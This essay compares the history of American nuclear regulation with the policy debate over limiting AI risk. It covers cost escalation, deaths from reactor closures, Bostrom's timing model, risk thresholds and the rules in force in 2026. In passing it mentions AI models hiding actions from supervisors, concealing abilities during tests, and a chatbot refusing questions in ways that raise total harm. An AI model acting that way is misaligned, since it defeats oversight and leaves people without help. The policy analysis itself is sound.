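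Chernobyl is poor evidence that the later American rules saved lives. Unlike Chernobyl, American plants of the 1960s already had containment buildings and reactors that tended to lose power when the water boiled. Comparing them with Chernobyl therefore can't show whether a plant licensed in 1985 was much safer than one licensed in 1970.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

In 1971 a new reactor cost only slightly more per kilowatt than a new coal plant. Charles Komanoff, an energy economist critical of nuclear power, calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that by 1978 the cost of reactors had risen 142 percent after inflation, and the cost of coal plants 68 percent. He attributed much of both increases to stricter rules, but he thought the reactor rules were largely justified. For a country with 100 reactors to face the same total risk as a country with 10, each of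 its reactors must be ten times as safe.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that the cost of American plants more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Plants begun after 1970 cost an average of 3.4 times the original estimate, before interest. Costs also rose within each of the four most common reactor designs, so repeating a design did not make it cheaper.

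Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the rise in the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The government's cost database lists the growing number of safety rules as a cause, along with rework, repeated design changes, inflexible quality checks and low morale, but gives no estimate of how much each contributed.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the direct cost of a nuclear plant's containment building rose between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety regulation, counting the inspections and quality checks that slowed work on the site. Another 30 percent came from research and redesign, which often had safety as one of its aims. The remaining 40 percent came from other declines in productivity, which the researchers think rules may have influenced indirectly. These shares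 apply only to the containment building, which was 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant.

Thirty percent is therefore closer to a minimum for that building than an estimate for a whole reactor. The period also begins after several years of rapidly tightening rules. The physicist Bernard Cohen's figure in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) is much higher and leaves little room for any other cause. He claimed that changing regulations had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.

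There were clearly other causes. In a survey at six construction sites, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. They blamed 27 percent of the lost time on missing materials and tools, which is mainly a failure of management. Interest rates also mattered. Interest rose from about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s to 65 percent for those begun a decade later. At those shares, a plant that cost $1 billion before interest would cost about $1.5 billion in total if begun in the mid-1960s and $2.9 billion if begun a decade later.

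These causes are hard to separate, because delays from changing rules cost more when interest rates are high. Workers also lose time when a new requirement makes them redo finished work.

### France and South Korea

Reactors did not become this expensive everywhere. France built more than 50 reactors through one state-owned utility, using a few standard designs. Costs rose there too, but much more slowly. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that South Korean construction costs roughly halved between the early 1970s and 2008. Korea based many of its reactors on American designs and required containment buildings, so strict safety requirements do not necessarily make each new plant more expensive than the last.

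American builders faced frequent changes. By 1976 regulators had ordered 64 upgrades at a single reactor. Dozens of utilities were also each building their own version of a plant, often before they had finished designing it.

The Korean figures should be read with some caution. They came from the state utility, and Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independently checked cost data from South Korea, Japan and China are largely missing. In 2012 and 2013, Korean investigators also found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from skipped checks.

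### Devanney's case against the regulators

In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), Jack Devanney, an engineer who helped found the reactor design company ThorCon, blames regulation for most of nuclear power's high cost. He points out that American utilities built reactors in the 1960s for about the cost of coal plants, and that the physics hasn't changed since. In his view, nuclear power should still be one of the cheapest sources of electricity.

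He thinks the NRC's incentives explain what went wrong. The agency takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for the electricity a reactor produces or the coal smoke it prevents. It also charges applicants by the hour for reviewing their designs, so it loses nothing by taking longer.

Devanney also blames the belief that no dose of radiation is safe. If regulators demand every dose reduction the industry can afford, a company that finds a cheaper way to build reactors can afford more safety equipment. Regulators can then require that equipment, which uses up the saving. By his reasoning, nuclear power can never become much cheaper than its competitors.

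That description does not fit the American rule, which limited spending through the Appendix I guide of $1,000 per man-rem, though it would be fair for a rule with no limit. The NRC expects only small savings from its 2026 proposal to drop ALARA. Devanney's point about incentives does not depend on ALARA, and it applies better to accident rules, which had no such spending limit in the 1970s.

Critics also question his starting point, because General Electric and Westinghouse sold some of the first large plants at a fixed price below cost to attract customers. Oyster Creek in New Jersey, for example, cost its buyer only $66 million. Those low prices in the 1960s don't explain the whole rise, since Komanoff's figures begin in 1971 and costs more than doubled after that.

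The collapse in reactor orders also had other causes. American electricity demand grew about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterward. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors in the 1970s and early 1980s, about 40 percent of them before Three Mile Island. In an Energy Department survey of 100 cancellations, executives named regulation as a contributing factor in 38.

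These cancellations allow a rough estimate of how many deaths regulation might have caused. Suppose regulation was the deciding factor in all 38, each reactor would have produced 7 terawatt-hours a year, and coal plants produced that electricity instead. At 22 deaths per terawatt-hour, the American rate for coal in the early 2000s, that comes to about 5,900 deaths a year. The figure is probably too high for those 38, because executives often gave several reasons for cancelling and the country didn't need all of the electricity. But it leaves out any reactors that the rules deterred utilities from ordering.

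### Where fossil fuels replaced reactors

Researchers can study the effects of closing existing reactors more reliably than they can guess what utilities would have built under looser rules. Studies of closures in Tennessee, Germany and Japan have all found harm.

Inspections after Three Mile Island led the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants in 1985 for several years. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014), a working paper published in *Nature Energy* in 2017, compared pollution and birth weights before and after the closures in counties where coal generation rose by different amounts. Coal plants replaced almost all of the lost electricity, according to climatechange.ie. The Paradise plant in Kentucky accounted for almost a quarter of the increase in coal generation, and particle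 pollution around it rose 27 percent in 18 months.

Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* reports that average birth weight fell by about 134 grams after the shutdown, with the harm concentrated in the most polluted counties. That is a surprisingly large drop, since smoking throughout pregnancy typically lowers birth weight by roughly 200 grams. Because the estimate depends heavily on a few counties, a local change unrelated to the coal plants could have distorted it. Lincoln Daily News quotes Severnini saying that coal pollution "clearly" affected infant health, but in Eagle News he says only that infant health "may have deteriorated" in the most affected places. His study also measures the harm from the closures without estimating how dangerous the reactors were, and Browns Ferry had already had a serious fire in 1975.

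Germany closed almost half of its nuclear capacity immediately after Fukushima and the rest by 2023. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used hourly records from power plants and a machine learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The phase-out cost society an estimated €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths.

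People often quote higher figures from an earlier draft, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), which put the cost at about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes its estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The lower published range is still far above any plausible benefit from avoiding accidents. If each of the ten reactors that closed by 2017 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, an accident would have to cost €3 trillion, well over ten times the cost of Fukushima, to justify even the low estimate of the cost of closing them.

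The German estimates are weakest in their assumptions about what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. Its coal plants would have run less, but it might also have built fewer wind turbines and solar panels. Other estimates of the phase-out's total toll differ widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, gives 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes. Both come to about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so the difference probably comes mainly from assumptions about how much fossil fuel the reactors would have displaced, and for how long.

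After Fukushima, Japan stopped all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated that the higher prices led people to use less electricity and caused more deaths in very cold weather, presumably because people heated their homes less.

An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, and claimed that higher prices had killed more people than the accident. The revised version's abstract omits that claim. But the Japanese government was also urging people to save electricity, so some may have turned off their heating for that reason rather than because of higher prices. The study also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. A government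 could prevent many of the deaths the study does count by subsidising heating for poor and elderly people.

### The 1.84 million deaths prevented

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied each country's nuclear electricity, estimated the deaths this would have caused, and subtracted the deaths from nuclear power itself.

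They assumed that coal would have replaced any reactor that had produced more than 65 percent of its possible output, because coal plants also tend to run most of the time, and that gas would have replaced the others. Worldwide, this meant 95 percent coal and 5 percent gas. They used average death rates of 28.67 per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power.

Coal's death rate is ten times that of gas, so the answer depends largely on which fuel replaces nuclear power. The other rows in this table use the same method for different replacements and treat the world as one country.

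| What replaces nuclear power | Deaths prevented, 1971–2009 |
|---|---|
| 95 percent coal, 5 percent gas | 1.84 million |
| Half coal, half gas | about 1.1 million |
| All gas | about 185,000 |
| All coal, at the American death rate of 2020 | about 130,000 |

Kharecha and Hansen defend their assumption well. Most of the reactors dated from before 1990, when efficient gas plants that could run all day were not yet available. Coal was also the world's largest source of electricity throughout the period. France would probably have burned more oil, but oil is nearly as deadly as coal. The death rates add more uncertainty, since the researchers' range for coal runs from a quarter of the average to four times the average.

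The estimate is strong evidence that building reactors saved a great many lives. It doesn't show how many more reactors would have been built under looser rules, and it assumes that reactors kept the safety record they had under the existing rules.

### Adding a rule and removing the system

Suppose the longer licence reviews cut a reactor's chance of a serious accident, initially 1 in 10,000 a year, by 42 percent, the same as the difference in Benson's event reports. Over 40 years, that would prevent 0.0017 accidents per reactor. If each accident killed 60,000 people, a high estimate of Chernobyl's death toll, the longer review would save about 100 lives per reactor.

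A one-gigawatt reactor running at 55 percent of capacity, the average in the early 1980s, produced 4.8 terawatt-hours a year. A coal plant producing that much at 22 deaths per terawatt-hour would kill about 106 people. If coal filled the gap, delaying the reactor by one year would therefore cancel out the lives saved. But utilities were still building during much of the review, so a review that took five years longer did not necessarily delay a plant by five years.

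The result depends on how dangerous the reactor was to begin with. If the starting risk was 1 in 1,000 a year, the longer review would save about 1,000 lives, enough to justify a delay of more than nine years. Early rules, such as those requiring containment and backup cooling, addressed large or unknown risks, while later ones mostly reduced a risk that was already small. A regulator could keep all the early rules and still reject many of the later ones.

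The rule about large pipes is a good candidate for loosening. In about 2,500 reactor-years of American operation, no such pipe had suddenly broken, and the industry asked the NRC to let plants prepare for a smaller break. The NRC worked on the change for years before dropping it. But some proposals to do less are harmful, as Davis-Besse showed.

The studies of closed reactors also support strict rules in one respect. Germany and Japan shut their plants because of the accident at Fukushima, which a Japanese parliamentary inquiry called "man-made" and blamed partly on regulators who were too close to the industry. If stricter oversight had made the owner build a higher sea wall or protect its backup generators, it might have prevented both the accident and the deaths that followed when other reactors closed.

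## What the comparison implies for limits on AI risk

People on both sides of the debate about AI regulation cite nuclear power. Opponents of strict limits point out that utilities burned coal instead of building reactors. Supporters point to the licensing and safety engineering that kept serious accidents rare. The nuclear record partly supports both sides, because early safeguards such as containment buildings probably saved many lives, while some later rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented. Either lesson applies to AI only if the risks and benefits of AI are similar to those of nuclear power in the relevant ways.

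### Nuclear power as a warning

The usual argument against strict limits is that an AI regulator, like the NRC in Devanney's account, would take the blame for accidents but get no credit for benefits. If it held back a system that could have found a cancer drug, the patients who died without the drug would not know it had been possible.

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, the research group AI Impacts accepts much of this history but draws a different conclusion from it. No reactor begun after 1978 opened in the United States until 2023. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts blames regulation for the shortfall and thinks the rules probably slowed economic growth. But the economy kept growing and society did not collapse, so the group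 concludes that ordinary regulation could stop advanced AI without a disaster or a police state.

The history of nuclear power shows that regulation can stop a technology, but stopping one can also do harm. More reactors would have prevented some of the 460,000 deaths that Henneman and colleagues attribute to American coal plants, and a society can fail to notice a loss of that size.

Strict rules may not raise costs for AI the way they did for nuclear power. A reactor took a decade to build, so new rules often forced a company to redo finished work while it paid interest on its loans. Companies train AI models in months and can usually adapt to a new rule in their next model. The main drawback of strict AI rules would be delay.

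Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate that cost. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and stop ageing. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

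(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. The model also compares launching immediately with never launching. In later versions, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time. When the initial risk is high, it is then often better to wait, though usually for less than ten years.

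A regulator needs to know how many people would die because of a year's delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, a one-year delay that reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points would, in expectation, save more of the people alive today than would die because of it.

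Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and assumes that people care about little except their own wellbeing. He thinks most people would refuse the chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1 percent risk of everyone being killed. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom partly acknowledges these objections in a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he writes that he set aside how to minimise the risk of extinction and that an overall judgment would need to include other important factors. His calculation shows that delay could lead to many deaths, but it can't show that preventing those deaths outweighs everything he left out.

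### Nuclear power as a model

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern bombs, arms races and treaties, but a newer group looks at how governments regulate power plants and other dangerous industries. These newer works recommend a single expert regulator, compulsory reporting of accidents and near misses, and limits on risk that the regulator sets in advance. Some also propose "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below those limits.

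Hatz describes this group as optimistic. None of the lessons she reports from them is about the people who died because utilities burned coal instead of building reactors.

Affirmative safety is a form of screening. With numerical limits, it would be stricter than American reactor licensing, which doesn't require applicants to prove that their plants meet the 1986 safety goals.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose an approach closer to that of the NRC, which uses its safety goals to judge its own rules and requires plants to follow those rules. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on capability tests, because these are more reliable than risk estimates. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by requiring that a model's release not raise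 the chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards if a model has it, such as being able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

Choosing a numerical limit on AI risk is difficult. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. The highest frequency that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year. Requiring AI to meet "the standard of other dangerous industries" could therefore mean limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

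AI companies have mostly avoided choosing how much risk to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover only written policies, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

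### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison but a library book does so equally well, the chatbot adds little danger. This approach is a form of Huber's argument that regulators should compare a new product with its substitutes.

Koessler and colleagues favour this approach for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They want companies to measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. For a danger that exists only because of AI, such as a system that escapes human control, the risk without AI is zero, so all of it is marginal.

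Huber's comparison made sense because the new product would replace the old one. A new AI model often replaces nothing, since the earlier models remain available to anyone who wants to misuse them. A company that cites a competitor's dangerous model can therefore claim only that the danger would exist without its own model, not that its model reduces the danger.

The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If the baseline is the latest AI model, it rises every time a company releases a riskier one. Suppose each company allows itself 10 percent more risk than the most dangerous model already on the market. After 12 releases at that limit, the latest model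 is more than three times as dangerous as the one on the market at the start, although every company kept to its own limit. The paper calls this a "boiling frog" problem. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk against their competitors.

Matters get worse if companies count competitors' unreleased models when calculating how much risk their own would add. Suppose two companies are each developing a model that would raise the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 percent to 2 percent, and that criminals would gain nothing from having both. If each company assumes the other will release its model, each calculates that its own adds no risk. Both release their models, and the chance of an attack doubles. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead all companies to behave recklessly.

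A fixed baseline, such as the world before general-purpose AI, would avoid both problems. But defenders of marginal risk can reply that withholding a model does not improve safety when an equally dangerous one is freely available, and that the company's customers lose the benefits. A regulator could accept that argument from a single company and still limit the total risk from all models. Nobody in the United States or Europe has set such a limit.

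### Whether AI replaces something more dangerous

The case for looser reactor rules depended on a comparison with coal, which had a measurable death toll and which reactors could directly replace. Some uses of AI allow a similar comparison. Crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, so a regulator can compare deaths per mile for self-driving cars and human drivers. Huber's method works well here. A rule that kept a self-driving car off the road until it was almost perfect would repeat the mistake he described.

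In 1975 an engineer could calculate that a large reactor would replace about 7 terawatt-hours of coal power a year. A general-purpose AI model has no single alternative to compare it with, as nuclear power has coal. Bostrom argues that the alternative is continued deaths from disease and ageing, which kill far more people than coal does. That death toll is well measured, but nobody has measured how much of it AI would prevent, so the number of lives the next model will save can only be forecast.

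The benefits may also not require the most dangerous systems. If a specialised drug-design program could provide much of the medical progress, strict limits on the most capable general-purpose models would cause fewer deaths than Bostrom assumes. But if curing ageing requires superintelligence, delay would cause as many deaths as he suggests.

### Who bears the risk

A reactor accident does most of its harm in one region, where people usually get electricity from the plant and elect the government that licenses it. An AI model made in California could help someone attack a city on another continent. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a risk threshold for AI may need to count harm anywhere in the world.

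Consent was a weak reason to treat reactors more strictly than coal, because nobody agreed to breathe coal smoke either. It is a better reason for limits on AI, since a country that delays AI doesn't expose anyone to a new danger. Bostrom would reply that waiting leaves sick people to die, and that many of them might accept the risk. Whoever decides will impose that decision on people who would have chosen differently.

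One way to make developers bear more of the risk is to copy nuclear liability law. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers pay for AI catastrophes up to a fixed limit, even if they were not careless, and requiring them to buy insurance. He thinks a limit much above $200 billion would not make companies more careful. The American liability limit for a nuclear accident is about $16 billion.

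Trout expects insurers to do some of a regulator's work. Disasters would be too rare for them to set prices from past losses, so they would have to study how disasters could happen and inspect AI companies, as nuclear insurers inspect plants. He also cites the inspection body that the nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island. It once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the company's board and the NRC the warnings that the utility had ignored.

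Insurance could work for a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, but not for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Trout limits his proposal to risks that companies can insure, and does not think insurance can fully replace regulation.

### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe

Nuclear analysts could eventually use about 14,400 reactor-years of experience, along with failure records for pumps, valves and relays. AI analysts have much less evidence. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents and that researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The available information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the terrorists who might use them.

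Ziosi and colleagues write that the lack of relevant historical data makes it hard to estimate the risk of losing control of an AI system. Public databases now collect reports of smaller AI failures, which can help, as a warning about the faulty valve might have helped at Three Mile Island. But two reactors of the same design have much more in common than two generations of AI models, so the record of one model is a weaker guide to the next. A human attacker can also change tactics to defeat a safeguard, unlike a faulty valve.

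The closest nuclear parallel is the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, which had no usable estimate of the chance of a major accident and relied on physical safeguards instead. The European Union's code of practice for AI likewise lets a company describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical" without giving a probability, and requires a safety margin in case tests have missed some of a model's abilities. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave out the margin.

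Some researchers want developers to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies whose hazards they understood. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown dangers and may create false confidence.

### The rules in force in October 2026

Governments in the United States and Europe do not regulate AI strictly, so the warning drawn from nuclear power is less relevant than it would be if they did.

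The European Union has the strongest rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. In July, however, the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until at least December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

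California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The law's revenue threshold for large developers is $500 million a year, so a single fine can be at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, WXXI News reports.

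On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Question | American reactors | General-purpose AI in the EU and the United States, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company need a licence before it starts? | Yes | No |
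| Has a regulator set a numerical goal for deaths? | Yes, in 1986 | No |
| Who chooses how much risk is acceptable? | The NRC | Mostly the developer |
| Can an agency stop an unsafe product? | Yes | The European Commission can order a model off the market; the American rules above give no agency that power |

These rules also count against both main explanations of why reactors faced strict regulation. AI is new and many people fear it could cause a catastrophe, so new-risk bias and fear of catastrophe both predict strict rules. One possible reason for the looser rules on AI is timing. Congress required reactor licences in 1954, when hardly any company had a reactor to defend, whereas AI developers were already large and popular businesses when lawmakers began to consider regulating them.

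### Expected deaths from a very small chance

Reactors were less dangerous than coal even with the possibility of a meltdown. To make them as dangerous, each accident would have had to kill far more people than the 60,000 in the highest estimate for Chernobyl. A reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material, which limits how many people an accident can kill.

Nobody has identified a similar limit on how many people AI could kill. If AI has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 800 deaths a year. Nuclear accidents with the highest death toll estimated for Chernobyl would have to happen every 75 years to cause as many deaths on average.

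| Yearly chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | A small fraction of the toll of one large coal plant |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Four large coal plants at the European death rate |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Five times the toll of all American coal plants in 2020 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | About 18 times the yearly toll of American coal plants in the early 2000s |
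| 1 in 130 | 62 million | Every death in the world from any cause |

At the NRC's value of about $10 million per death avoided, removing a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of AI killing all 8 billion people would be worth $8 billion a year, because that chance amounts to 800 expected deaths a year. That would pay for a great deal of testing and security, but the risk would not justify stopping a technology that saved more than 800 lives a year. Expected deaths equal lives saved when the yearly chance of catastrophe equals the number of lives AI saves each year divided by 8 billion. That chance is 1 in 800,000 if AI saves 10,000 lives a year, and 1 in 8,000 if it saves a million. A credible estimate above that level would be a decisive reason for strict limits, even if the catastrophe were still very unlikely in any given year.

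The NRC's safety goal for prompt deaths was meant for the few people who live within a mile of a nuclear plant, so applying the same number to AI could permit far more deaths. The goal allows each of those neighbours a risk of prompt death of about 5 in 10 million a year. An AI system that exposed everyone on Earth to that risk would meet the goal, yet the expected toll would be about 4,000 deaths a year.

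Koessler and colleagues found limits on how often accidents that kill 1,000 people may happen. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that kills 8 billion people is between 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 800 quadrillion a year. No company could show that its model met such a limit, so the rule would amount to a ban.

The main objection to the calculation is that nobody can measure the probability. No test can distinguish a chance of 1 in 10 million from a chance of 1 in 10 billion, although the first implies a thousand times as many expected deaths. Critics of any new technology could imagine a way for it to kill everyone, assign that a tiny probability and demand a ban.

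Counting future generations makes this problem worse. Haggstrom quotes an older claim by Bostrom that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If so, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction is at least as bad as a billion deaths, and almost any imagined danger would outweigh almost any benefit. Haggstrom, who strongly favours caution about AI, has written that he would feel "extremely uneasy" if politicians took that claim literally.

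Supporters of strict limits can reply that ignorance doesn't make a probability small. The writer Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, or about 1 in 450 a year if spread over a century. His figure is an opinion, but even if the yearly chance were a thousand times lower, AI would still cause nearly 18,000 expected deaths a year. To be confident that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10 million, someone must be at least 99.99 percent sure that it is not as high as 1 in 1,000. The nuclear experts of the 1960s would have been wrong to claim that much certainty, since Rasmussen's team later found a core melt to be about 50 times as likely as the AEC had expected.

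This reply is persuasive only if there is some evidence for the danger, since a person could say the same about any doomsday prediction. In 1966 the AEC's advisers did not know how often a molten core would break through a containment building, but they could describe how it would happen. Similarly, AI testers can check whether a model can carry out the steps that a catastrophe would require, such as helping a novice make a virus or hiding its actions from its human supervisors. A model that can do these things needs strong safeguards even if nobody can calculate the risk. The case for restricting a model that can't do them is much weaker, although Stelling and colleagues warn that an advanced system might conceal its abilities during tests.

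### Rare disasters and everyday harms

Limits on routine radiation did nothing to prevent meltdowns. Similarly, a rule that makes a chatbot give more careful medical advice does not stop anyone from stealing the model and using it to attack a power grid. A regulator that treats every safety rule as protection against catastrophe will put too much effort into preventing some harms and too little into preventing others.

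The lesson of ALARA applies most directly to everyday errors, because they are frequent enough to count and there is usually something to compare them with. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful medical advice once in 100,000 answers, while the websites people would otherwise use do so once in 10,000. Without a filter, a million questions lead to 10 harmful answers. Now suppose a filter halves the chatbot's error rate but makes it refuse a fifth of the questions. The chatbot then gives 4 harmful answers, and the people it turns away get 20 from the websites. The filter raises the total from 10 to 24, even though the chatbot itself gives fewer harmful answers.

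These numbers are invented, but a regulator could collect real ones. It could also set a price for preventing each harm, as the NRC's Appendix I did for each man-rem. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call ALARA and its British equivalent vague and blame them for excessive caution. A stated price would answer much of that criticism.

Some everyday harms are hard to count, as deaths from coal smoke were for decades. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI can do harm gradually, over many conversations, and that a test of single answers will miss this. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT gave him harmful advice. They also mention early research on harm to education, mental health and judgment. Companies' frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator that did the same could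 overlook harm that is large in total but spread across many people, as American regulators did with coal.

### Which mistakes people can correct

Opponents of strict limits can accept that today's rules are light and still worry that they will become stricter. Licensing for the most capable AI models might start as a short review and become a long one, as reactor licensing did. The people harmed by the delay would be hard to identify, so they would have little influence.

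Supporters of strict limits reply that a society can loosen a rule that turns out to be too strict, as the NRC now proposes to do with ALARA, but can't undo an extinction. This is their best argument, because a rule that is too loose could do far more harm than one that is too strict. But the NRC took about fifty years to reconsider, and loosening the rule can't reverse the deaths coal smoke caused in the meantime.

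Bostrom's own results suggest a policy that some people on each side could accept. For many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully releasing it. If superintelligence would prevent every death in the world, about 10 million people would die during a two-month review who could otherwise have been saved. The review would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 800. If superintelligence would prevent only 1 percent of deaths, a reduction of about 1 in 80,000 would be enough. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. A review with no deadline, or one that applied to only one of several competing companies, might be an example.
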